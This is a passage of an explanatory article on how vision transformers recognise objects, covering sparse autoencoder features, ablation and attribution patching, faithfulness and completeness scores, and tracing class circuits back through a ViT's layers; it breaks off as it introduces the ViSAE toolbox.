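# How vision transformers recognise objects: tracing class features to parts, context and spurious cues

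## What is a vision transformer, and what is a circuit in one?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a vector, and updating those vectors through a stack of layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design from transformers that process language. With enough training images, the ViT matched or beat the convolutional networks that then dominated computer vision.

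High accuracy doesn't show what a network bases its predictions on. A network that labels a photograph "freight car" may be responding to the wheels and the container, to the rails underneath, or to graffiti on the side. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, trace the label back through the layers to the internal features that produced it. They call the resulting small subgraph of features and connections a circuit.

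### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the model, with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P, so the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's token. The two numbers match by coincidence, and larger ViTs use longer vectors. An extra token, the CLS token, goes at the front, bringing the total to 197. It corresponds to no patch and gathers information from the other tokens through the layers. The network also adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that is different for each place in the sequence. Before training, these embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of a picture.

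Twelve layers follow, each with two blocks. The attention block contains twelve heads. A head compares every token with every other, computes a weight for each pair, and uses the weights to move a mixture of information into each token. Tokens exchange information nowhere else. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately: it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function and contracts them again. Neither block overwrites the token. Each one adds its output to what is already there:

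z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before it enters the block. The running sum for each token is its residual stream. Blocks only add to this stream, so the final vector of the CLS token equals its starting vector plus the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Much of circuit analysis depends on separating this sum into its terms.

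A final linear layer turns the last CLS vector into one number per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs. In this field, a feature is a direction in the network's activations that responds to one recognisable thing, such as green colour or a wheel. A class feature is a late-layer feature that responds to one object class and strongly raises that class's logit.

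### Three training regimes

Circuit studies usually compare three ways of training the same architecture. A supervised ViT learns from labelled photographs and computes the class score itself. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained theirs on collections of up to 303 million images, then replaced the classification layer and continued training on ImageNet.

CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from images paired with captions. One network turns the image into a vector, and a second does the same for the text. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so to classify an image, a user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a freight car". The logit for each class is the dot product of the image vector and that class's text vector. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues,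 2026) scores OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, this way.

DINO and its successor DINOv2, both from Meta, are trained without labels or captions. A "student" network and a "teacher" network receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's weights. DINOv2 adds a second task, in which some patches are hidden from the student and it learns to match the teacher's output for them. The trained network turns each image into a vector, and similar images get vectors that are close together. Researchers add class names afterwards, commonly by freezing the network and training one linear layer on labelled images.

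In CLIP, a circuit for "freight car" therefore depends on the wording of the text. In DINOv2, it depends on a layer trained later, so it partly describes which of the available features that layer uses.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

The idea of a circuit is older than the ViT. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and defined a circuit as a subgraph of features and the weighted connections between them. In a convolutional network, each neuron responds to a small window of the layer below, and the network applies the same grid of weights at every position in the image. Activity at a given spot in the window excites the neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

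Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cars in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1. Its connections from a wheel detector in the previous layers are excitatory at the bottom of its input window, and those from a detector for car windows are excitatory at the top. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes the full circuit diagram as three grids of weights, the third coming from a detector for car bodies. Researchers can read this arrangement (windows above, wheels below, a body joining them) from the weights without running the network on any images.

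Hamblin and colleagues asked what justifies keeping those three connections and dropping the others, and how much of the car neuron's behaviour remains after the simplification. They also pointed out that the diagram explains the car neuron using a wheel detector in the previous layer, which itself needs an explanation.

The diagram was possible because a convolutional weight is local and stays the same for every image. An attention head in a ViT computes its weights from each image's tokens, and any patch can draw on any other. With 197 tokens there are 197² = 38,809 such weights per head, or about 5.6 million across the 144 heads, and all of them change from image to image. The head that carries wheel information from the lower left of one picture may carry it from the middle of another. Since no fixed table links a wheel at one position to a car at another, researchers have to run the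 network on images and measure these links.

### From neurons to features

The second difficulty, already visible in InceptionV1, is that some neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One layer after the car detector, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, with no neuron dedicated to cars. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons quickly make circuit diagrams hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

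Olah and colleagues call the underlying arrangement superposition. The network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so a later layer can usually recover which of the two was present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active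 at the same time. Superposition works far better in high-dimensional spaces, because n dimensions hold only n directions at exact right angles, but a number of nearly perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far the toy results apply to real networks.

We have even less reason to treat single coordinates as meaningful in a transformer's residual stream. We can rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the network will compute the same thing with entirely different coordinates. If the residual stream contains features, they are directions that researchers have to find.

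A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual instrument for finding them. It is a small network that rewrites one layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed on language models at OpenAI, takes a residual-stream vector x and computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

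x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The SAE first subtracts a learned offset b_pre from x. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc then scores one feature in the dictionary, which holds many more features than x has dimensions. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score, to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² without specifying what the features should be. If "wheel" and "dog" share neurons but rarely occur together, giving each its own dictionary entry is the most accurate way to rebuild both kinds of vector from few active features.

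Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalising the size of the scores, which also pushed every genuine activation towards zero. TopK avoids this and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. It does not prevent another common fault, in which features "die", or stop activating altogether, during training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, as much as 90% of the dictionary was dead until the researchers changed the initialisation and added a second loss term that reactivates dead features.

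An SAE's reconstruction x̂ never matches the activation x exactly, leaving an error ε = x − x̂. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applied TopK SAEs to every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, accepted an SAE if it left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Even a small error can matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their largest SAE, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Careful circuit studies therefore include the error as a separate node in the graph.

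A good reconstruction also does not guarantee features that a person can name. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual quality measures for vision SAEs with a score for how well a written description of a feature predicts where it activates. The measures, which included reconstruction, sparsity and how little the dictionary directions overlap, did not correlate with that score or with one another. A label such as "wheel" on an SAE feature is an interpretation that someone has to check against images.

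### Ablation, patching and two scores

To learn whether a feature matters, researchers change it and measure the effect on the logit. One method, ablation, replaces the activation of a feature or component with a neutral value. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a language-model study that introduced methods later used in vision work, uses the mean over a dataset, while *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the median. Zero is often a poor choice, because setting a whole layer to zero damages the network so badly that almost any explanation looks good by comparison. For example, when an SAE's reconstructions replace GPT-4's activations, the model performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute, yet the SAE scores 98.2% when measured against zero ablation.

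Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input. The researcher runs the model on a clean image and a corrupted one, then copies chosen activations from one run into the other. Żukowska and colleagues make their corrupted images by cutting out the object, such as a zebra, and using a generative model to fill the hole with plausible background. They then use activations from the clean image for connections inside a proposed circuit, and activations from the corrupted image for all other connections.

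The choice of replacement decides what can show up at all. With the zebra painted out, the grassland is still present in both runs, so whatever the grassland contributes to the score largely cancels, and the circuit describes the object's contribution. Replacement by a median over the whole dataset removes the grassland's contribution too, and a background feature can then appear in the circuit. (Testing every feature by a separate run would take too long, and most studies estimate the effects from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching.)

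Two scores answer the question that Hamblin and colleagues put to the car diagram. Let m be the measure of interest, for example the logit of the target class minus the average logit over all classes. Write m(G) for its value in the full model, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and m(∅) for its value when everything is. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

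Completeness is the same quantity for the model without the circuit, with m(G∖C) in place of m(C). Suppose that m(G) = 12, m(∅) = 2, m(C) = 10 and m(G∖C) = 3:

faithfulness = (10 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.8

completeness = (3 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.1

The circuit alone preserves 80% of the effect, and the rest of the network alone preserves only 10%. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, and some papers report one minus the value to avoid confusion. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and poorly on completeness. If m(G∖C) were 9, completeness would be 0.7. The circuit would still be sufficient, but the network would have a second route to the same answer that the circuit left out. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when the ablation removes features that were lowering the class score.

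Żukowska and colleagues define faithfulness differently. They call a circuit faithful if restricting the network to it lowers classification accuracy by no more than a small tolerance. Percentages from their study are therefore not directly comparable with percentages based on this ratio.

### Parts, context cues and spurious cues

A circuit can be perfectly faithful to a network that has learned the wrong thing, so its features still need sorting. A part feature responds to a component of the object, such as the wheels or container of a freight car. A context cue is anything outside the object that the model uses as evidence, such as the rails. A spurious cue is one that the model relies on even though it doesn't make the object what it is, so the prediction fails when one appears without the other. Graffiti is the standard example, since many of ImageNet's freight cars carry it. A cue can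 be spurious even when it is on the object, as graffiti is, because a freight car doesn't need graffiti to be a freight car and graffiti also appears on walls.

Context is often legitimate evidence. A dark, box-shaped blur is more likely to be a freight car on a railway line than on a lake, so a classifier that ignored the rails would lose useful information. Statistics alone cannot separate legitimate cues from spurious ones. Marks and colleagues built a test in which a person's gender predicted their profession perfectly throughout the training data, so a classifier using gender would be as accurate on that data as one using the intended signal. They argue that gender was the wrong signal because nobody intended the classifier to use it. By that standard, relying on the rails is harmless in a tool that sorts holiday photographs but a serious fault in one that has to find derailed cars beside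 the track.

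## What do the features at each depth respond to?

A circuit for "freight car" can contain only features that the network has, so the first step is to list those features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides the first systematic list to cover all of a ViT's layers. It labels 200 SAE features at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, for a total of about 6,600, which implies eleven layers per model.

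### Labelling 6,600 features by hand

The annotators judged each feature by the images, classes and individual patches that activate it most strongly. In the early layers, whole images help little because a feature often responds to a single patch. A photograph of a street, for example, doesn't show which detail activated the feature.

Researchers tested whether SAE features were easier to interpret than raw neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from both kinds and rated each as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which kind it was. Because interpretability researchers may be quick to see patterns, 16 students from outside the field also rated displays for about two hours each. Both groups scored SAE features well above neurons at every layer.

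The scores were lowest in the middle layers. Features there often respond to things that are hard to spot and name, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a perspective view. A middle-layer feature without a label is therefore not necessarily noise.

In all three models, the early features mostly respond to colours, lines and other patterns within one patch, and the later ones to recognisable things. The feature L0#5 (number 5 in layer 0, the first layer) responds to L-shaped corners, but not when a patch boundary splits the corner. A convolutional network largely avoids this problem because its windows overlap, whereas a ViT divides the image into patches before processing it. By layer 5, the network has combined information from many patches, and L5#156 responds to the foreheads of various animals, even when they look very different.

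The forehead feature responds to a part, but the study's statistics can't show how common such features are, because its "object" category includes a dog, a dog's nose, the sky and the ground. In deeper layers, features for concrete things become more common and features for colours less common. But the counts don't show whether features for parts appear before features for whole objects, and they don't separate objects from possible context cues such as the sky.

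### Curve and position detectors

Curve detectors are among the best-known features of convolutional networks. To look for them in the ViT, the researchers generated images with a curve in every patch, varied its angle and curvature, and plotted each feature's highest activation against the angle to get a tuning curve. In the second layer, each curve detector responds to one angle, and together the detectors span all the angles.

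Position detectors respond to a place in the picture, whatever it contains. The researchers found them automatically, by computing how much a feature's firing reveals about position:

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of patches, f_p is how often the feature fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. One that always fires in a single column of a 14 × 14 grid and never elsewhere scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms. The researchers counted every feature above 0.05 as a position detector, and other reasonable cut-offs gave similar results.

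Position detectors in early layers respond to a row, a column or a single patch, while those in later layers respond to broader, blurrier regions. Together they cover the whole image. InceptionV1's car detector encodes windows above wheels in the spatial layout of its weights. A ViT's weights have no such layout, and position features are one way it could represent the same arrangement.

### How well the order holds up

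*From Colors to Classes*, an automated study of raw neurons, found much the same progression. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four ViTs: a supervised one, CLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden patches. They ran about 113,000 images through each network, then used CLIP to choose the word that best fitted the images activating each neuron, from a list of 20,000 common English words. They kept only neurons whose match was better than their layer's average, a little over 300 of the 768 per layer.

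Colours are the largest category in the first layer, where 19 of the supervised ViT's neurons share the label "green", but colour labels have almost disappeared by the last layer. Textures are most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominate at the end. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubles with depth, from fewer than 100. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shows a similar sequence, but each of its early neurons receives input from only a small window of the image, which limits what it can respond to. A ViT can use the whole image from the first layer, so its architecture doesn't impose this order.

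Two quite different methods thus give the same order, with colours first and objects late. The middle step in the popular summary, "colours, then parts, then objects", has weaker support. Dorszewski and colleagues have no category for parts either, and a list of English words has no entry for a curve at a particular angle. The evidence for a parts stage is mostly individual examples like the forehead feature.

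The order also depends on training. In MAE, almost half of the labelled middle-layer neurons respond to textures and materials. In CLIP, about a quarter of the labelled late-layer neurons respond to activities such as golf and cooking. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that this comes from CLIP's training captions, which often describe what people are doing. SAEs trained for *VisualScratchpad* (2026) on six layers of a 24-layer CLIP model show position and colour early, objects in the middle and whole scenes late, so objects are not always the final stage.

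In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) gave ViTs images of stripes at 36 orientations and measured how closely each layer arranges them by angle. Across all pairs of images, they correlated the difference between the two activation vectors with the difference in angle. In most models, this correlation rises in the early layers and falls later. In the DINO models, it stays high until about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece, it drops sharply after about 10%, and in MAE it is still rising at the last layer.

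Yet a linear readout recovered the angle of the stripes with a score above 95% at every layer tested in every model, including the late layers, where the stripes no longer determine which images have similar vectors. A class feature could therefore use the angle directly, with no part feature in between.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) could read a patch's exact position from DINOv2's activations up to layer 8, after which accuracy fell sharply. The position information left in the final layers is close to a two-dimensional map of the image. This is consistent with the position detectors blurring with depth.

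In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the CLS token at many layers and training checkpoints, and matched features that fire on the same images. They found that some features are detectable at many layers at once. Others move during training, mostly near the start, and more often towards earlier layers than deeper ones. A feature found at layer 5 may therefore also exist at other layers.

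### Which features does a classifier use?

A network can contain a feature that has no influence on the class. Fel and colleagues measured the difference in DINOv2, using a dictionary of 32,000 features, which they call concepts. (Ordinary SAEs can learn different dictionaries from one run to the next, so they used a variant designed to be more stable.) They approximated the activations as A ≈ ZD, where Z records how strongly each concept fires and D holds the concepts' directions. A linear classifier with weights W then computes

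AWᵀ ≈ Z(DWᵀ)

Each row of DWᵀ gives one concept's effect on every class score. Multiplying that row by the concept's average activation measures how much the classifier relies on the concept.

Classification uses a broad range of concepts from the dictionary, including objects and their parts. Other tasks use different concepts. When Fel and colleagues trained a layer to outline objects instead, all of its 50 most important concepts responded to borders. Hundreds of other concepts fire only on the register tokens, extra tokens that, like the CLS token, don't correspond to any patch. The ones the researchers inspected respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion, so they don't fit on a scale from colours to objects.

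For many classes, the most important concepts also include one that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". In a photograph of a rabbit, it fires across the surroundings but not on the rabbit itself. It stopped firing when the researchers masked the rabbit, so it does not simply detect background. They interpret it as a kind of negation, roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here", but acknowledge that it may instead be evidence about the rabbit spread over other tokens. Either would be useful to this classifier, which uses the average of all the patch tokens along with the CLS token.

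### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

"Elsewhere" is an extreme case of a general problem with labelling features by their most active patches. Attention copies information between tokens at each layer, so after ten layers, a token that started as a piece of floor may carry information about a face on the other side of the picture. A feature that responds to this information will be active on the floor patch, and an annotator who looks only at that patch will see floorboards, not the face.

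Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace a feature's activation on one token back to the image patches that caused it. They work backwards through the SAE encoder and the layers of the ViT, dividing the activation among the inputs at each step until every patch has a score. In one CLIP example, the feature is most active on a patch of background floor, but the highest-scoring patches show spilled pills. Han and colleagues named this feature "Despair" because it fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Another feature seems to respond to open mouths but also depends on the eyes and nose, so they describe it as a "roaring face".

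These scores are estimates, so the researchers tested them by adding patches to a blank image, highest score first. The feature's activation recovered much faster than when patches were ranked by how active the feature was on them. The scores gave a small gain even for features that fire in the expected place.

Han and colleagues checked how common the mismatch is by inspecting the first 100 features at each layer of a large CLIP model. They found few mismatches before layer 9, all in features that fire only on the CLS token. The share of mismatched features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The sample was small and judged by eye, but it suggests that most labels based on active patches are sound, and that the risk of a wrong label is greatest in the late layers, where class features are.

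The "Elsewhere" concept fires on the grass around a rabbit, but it depends mostly on the rabbit itself. Fel and colleagues found this by covering random parts of the image 8,000 times and measuring the effect on the concept. Someone who looked only at where the concept fires might mistake it for a context cue and conclude that the network uses grass to recognise rabbits.

### Strong activation and influence on the class

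Researchers may know what makes a feature fire without knowing how it affects the prediction. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that the units firing most strongly for a concept matter most. They instead learn a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's embedding space. They train it to place an image's activations close to both the image and the label that the model predicted for it. They then use the map to place each neuron or SAE feature in that space, where its distance from a class name such as "kit fox" shows how closely the two are related.

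For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues selected the five most relevant units in layer 10, then either doubled their activations or set them to zero. If the units support the class, doubling their activations should raise accuracy and zeroing them should lower it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and units | Selected by | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
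| Supervised ViT, SAE features | Activation strength | +3.68 | −22.77 |
| Supervised ViT, SAE features | MICLIP | +5.57 | −32.04 |
| CLIP, SAE features | Activation strength | +0.43 | −15.94 |
| CLIP, SAE features | MICLIP | +5.88 | −17.70 |
| Supervised ViT, neurons | Activation strength | −0.19 | −1.43 |
| Supervised ViT, neurons | MICLIP | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| CLIP, neurons | Activation strength | −8.05 | −23.30 |
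| CLIP, neurons | MICLIP | +1.10 | −1.50 |

Selecting by activation strength fails most clearly for CLIP's neurons. Removing the most active ones does great damage, but so does strengthening them, so they are important to the network without specifically supporting the class. Activation strength is a better guide for SAE features, though it still misses some of the most influential ones in both ViTs. In ResNet-50, however, selecting SAE features by activation strength worked slightly better than using MICLIP.

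Shi and colleagues also trained the map on only one kind of information at a time. In the supervised ViT, removing the features found using only the images lowered accuracy by about 24 points, compared with about 33 points for those found using only the model's predictions. Starting from the model's output, as circuit tracing does, helps to find the features behind a class.

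## How is a class feature traced back with sparse autoencoders?

Suppose a "freight car" feature activates strongly near the end of a supervised ViT. To trace it, researchers find the features in the previous layer that increased its activation, then the features that increased those, and so on back to the first layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* automates this search with an algorithm that takes a few seconds per image. The method builds on sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues developed for language models. These circuits are graphs whose nodes are SAE features and SAE errors.

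### Attribution patching

Ablating every feature in turn is slow. With 3,000 features at each of eleven layers, it could take 33,000 runs of the network for a single photograph.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, replaces those runs with a gradient. The gradient ∇_a m is the rate at which the class score m changes as a feature's activation a changes. If ablation would move the activation from a to a neutral value a′, the estimated fall in the score is

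m(a) − m(a′) ≈ ∇_a m · (a − a′)

Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, gives ∇_a m for every feature in one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, used the same approximation to score edges. This method outperformed the existing automated methods and used two forward passes and one backward pass.

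The formula extends a straight line from the current activation, so it is exact only if the score changes in a straight line between a and a′. In the small language model that Marks and colleagues studied, the estimates were accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers. They therefore switched to integrated gradients, which samples the gradient at ten points between the two values instead of one. This was more accurate but took more computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause significant false negatives, where components that matter receive low scores.

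### The algorithm

The residual replacement model rewrites the residual stream at each layer as a sum of SAE features plus the SAE's error. The features and the error all become nodes, so the graph includes everything in the stream. Edges run only between adjacent layers, so a feature that appears in layer 3 and still matters in layer 9 has to show up as a chain of similar nodes in between.

A wheel feature can fire on any of the 197 tokens, and a separate node for each token would make the graph unreadable. The researchers average each feature's activation over all tokens, which leaves one "wheel" node per layer. They argue that averaging loses little information because many tokens carry much the same features.

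The importance of an edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d is

I(u→d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u − u′)

Here u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset, and m, the class score, is the target class's logit minus the mean logit of all classes. The first factor is the change in m per unit of d, the second is the change in d per unit of u, and the last is how far u is from its median. Their product estimates how much u adds to the class score through d alone.

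The search then runs backwards:

1. In the last layer, keep the k features that matter most for the class.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edges to the features already kept, and keep the k features with the highest totals.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

The researchers' diagrams use k = 3, or about 33 nodes for a whole network. To trace a single feature rather than the class score, they set m to that feature's activation and run the same search.

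Step 2 counts only a feature's edges into the circuit, whereas earlier methods ranked a feature by its total effect through all downstream features, including those outside the circuit. A "gravel" feature that contributes a little to fifty features outside the circuit could rank highly under the earlier methods, but step 2 excludes it. Other details of the selection matter less. Keeping a fixed percentage of features, or adding features until their total importance passes a threshold, gives almost the same scores as keeping the top k.

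### A freight car in numbers

An invented example shows what the edge scores measure. Suppose that a class feature depends on three features in the layer below:

d = ReLU(0.5 · wheel + 0.8 · container + 0.4 · graffiti − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature stays off until the weighted sum exceeds 1. (In a real ViT, the attention block, the MLP block and the next SAE's encoder all lie between the two layers, and the gradient supplies weights that hold only near the current image.) One photograph gives activations of 2 for wheel, 1.5 for container and 3.5 for graffiti, so

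d = 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.4 − 1 = 2.6

Let the class score rise by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| Feature | Activation | Median | Edge score | d if only this feature is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.14 | 1.65 |
| Container | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Graffiti | 3.5 | 0 | 1.2 × 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.68 | 1.20 |

The scores are exact when only one feature is ablated. Removing the container lowers d by 1.2 and the class score by 1.44, as predicted. The three scores sum to 4.26, but ablating all three features lowers the class score by only 1.2 × 2.6 = 3.12. Removing the container and graffiti already brings d to zero, so removing the wheel as well can't lower it further. The sum is therefore too high by the wheel's score of 1.14.

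Graffiti has the smallest weight but the highest edge score because it is highly active in this photograph. With the other two features at their medians, graffiti still gives d = 0.05 + 1.4 − 1 = 0.45. A graffiti-covered wall with no train would therefore weakly activate the freight-car feature, while the wheel alone would leave it at zero. The edge scores of 1.14 and 1.68 do not show this difference, which is one reason to test a circuit by running it.

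The threshold can also hide an influence completely. If a fourth feature, "lake", has a weight of −1, a median of 0 and an activation of 3, the weighted sum falls to −0.4, so d and its gradient are both zero. Every edge into d then scores zero, including the one from "lake", although ablating "lake" would raise d to 2.6.

### Saving 200 backward passes

Averaging over tokens simplifies the diagram, but the calculation still involves every pair of tokens. If i runs over the tokens of the upstream feature and j over those of the downstream one, the edge score is

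I(u→d) = Σ_i Σ_j ∇_{d_j} m · ∇_{u_i} d_j · (u_i − u_i′)

Backpropagation differentiates one number at a time, so the obvious procedure needs a separate backward pass for each downstream feature on each token. With thousands of features and about 200 tokens, that is too many passes to be practical.

But the researchers need only the total over the tokens. They first compute ∇_{d_j} m for each token and freeze the results as constants c_j. They then combine the feature's activations into one number, s = Σ_j c_j d_j, and backpropagate from s. That single pass gives the gradient of s with respect to every upstream feature on every token, already summed over j. Multiplying each gradient by u_i − u_i′ and summing the products gives the edge scores.

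The Jacobian is the full table of derivatives of one set of numbers with respect to another. The Jacobian-vector product trick finds a weighted sum of its rows without filling in the table. It gives the same result about 200 times faster because it needs one backward pass per downstream feature instead of one per feature and token.

### Correcting the gradients

The gradients themselves are a bigger source of error. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) explains why methods that multiply inputs by gradients work better on older convolutional networks than on transformers. In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, the sum of each input times its gradient, plus the matching terms for the biases, exactly equals the output. Transformers contain operations that break this equality.

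Input times gradient can overstate a contribution when a function multiplies values that depend on the same input. For example, f(x) = x · x gives 9 at x = 3, but its gradient there is 6, so input times gradient gives 18, twice the true output. Attention involves this kind of multiplication because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the same tokens. So does GELU, the usual activation function in a ViT's MLP blocks, which multiplies x by a gate that depends on x. Layer normalisation instead makes the result too small. It divides a vector by its own standard deviation, so making the whole vector 1% longer leaves the output almost unchanged, and input times gradient is close to zero however much the vector matters.

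LibraGrad treats the factor that causes the error as a constant during the backward pass. It freezes the attention weights, the GELU gate and the denominator in layer normalisation, and does not change the forward pass. In the example, freezing one of the two x's gives 3 × 3 = 9, which is correct. The residual replacement model extends the correction to its SAEs, which also divide by a standard deviation before encoding and multiply by it afterwards.

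Mehri and colleagues tested their correction on maps of important image regions by hiding the highest-scoring regions first and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. Averaged over four datasets, the score of their best method on a ViT-B rose from 48.1 to 62.8. The score of plain input times gradient, the method most similar to the edge formula, rose only from 37.0 to 38.1. The gain was much larger in circuit tracing, where the correction raised faithfulness on CLIP from 52.2% to 82.3%.

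With the attention weights frozen, however, the corrected gradient leaves out any influence a feature has on the next layer by changing where an attention head draws its information from. If wheels matter because they direct a head towards the container, the gradient will attribute their effect to the container.

### How much of the prediction the circuits reproduce

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set. The table gives percentages in the order supervised ViT / DINOv2 / CLIP, and higher is better in every column.

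| Circuit | Faithfulness | Causality | 1 − completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 / 24.7 / 25.0 | not measured | 81.0 / 82.6 / 87.7 |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 / 42.8 / 32.4 | not measured | 94.2 / 94.4 / 95.4 |
| Random SAE features | 30.2 / 27.5 / 27.0 | 35.6 / 33.9 / 31.1 | 78.1 / 90.1 / 84.4 |
| SAE features, older selection, ordinary gradients | 64.9 / 58.9 / 50.7 | 46.9 / 42.2 / 40.3 | 94.2 / 99.0 / 99.3 |
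| SAE features, selection by edges, ordinary gradients | 74.2 / 64.1 / 52.2 | 48.6 / 43.4 / 43.0 | 93.4 / 98.8 / 99.2 |
| SAE features, full method | 94.1 / 85.1 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 54.8 / 53.8 | 99.6 / 99.8 / 99.7 |

Each percentage summarises circuits of eleven sizes, from no features to every feature in the dictionary. The researchers plot the score against the size and report the area under the curve. In the invented example, a circuit with only graffiti reproduces 0.45 of the 2.6 units of d, or 17%. Graffiti and container together reproduce 63%, and all three features reproduce 100%. A good method reaches a high score with few features. The 94.1% for the supervised ViT therefore measures how well the method ranks features, not how faithful the small diagrams with three features per layer are. Random features reach about 30% because the average includes the largest circuits, which contain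 every feature and so are perfectly faithful regardless of the order in which features were added.

The researchers clamp each faithfulness value to between 0 and 1 before averaging. This stops a value of, say, 1.3 at one size from making up for a poor result at another. But it also gives the circuit a perfect score at the size where it overshoots, even though it doesn't match the model there.

Even so, the lead over random features is too large for the averaging to explain. The lead over neurons is just as clear, but Marks and colleagues note that a circuit with SAE error nodes has an advantage over one built from neurons, because each SAE error counts as a single node but is a whole vector that may contain many things at once.

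Removing randomly chosen features already gives completeness scores between 78% and 90%, so a score above 99% is only a modest improvement.

Faithfulness and completeness both depend only on the final class score. A circuit with the right features but the wrong connections could score well on both, so the researchers added a third measure, causality. They ablate the circuit's features at one layer and measure the percentage drop in the activations of its features in later layers. A freight-car circuit that contained only graffiti would score 54%, since removing graffiti lowers d from 2.6 to 1.2. The real circuits also average about 54%, compared with about a third for random ones. The links in these circuits are real influences, but on average nearly half of a later feature's activation remains when the circuit's earlier features are ablated.

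High causality doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the class either. The researchers reimplemented Cross-Layer Attribution, a method for convolutional networks that ranks units by their effect on other layers rather than on the class. It matched or slightly exceeded the new method on causality, scoring 57.2% on the supervised ViT, but its faithfulness on that model was only 56.3%.

### ViSAE: automatic names and real ablations

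People have to look at images to work out what each node in a residual replacement model's circuit stands for. ViSAE, a toolbox that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Inside the Visual Mind*, automates this step and measures the edges differently.

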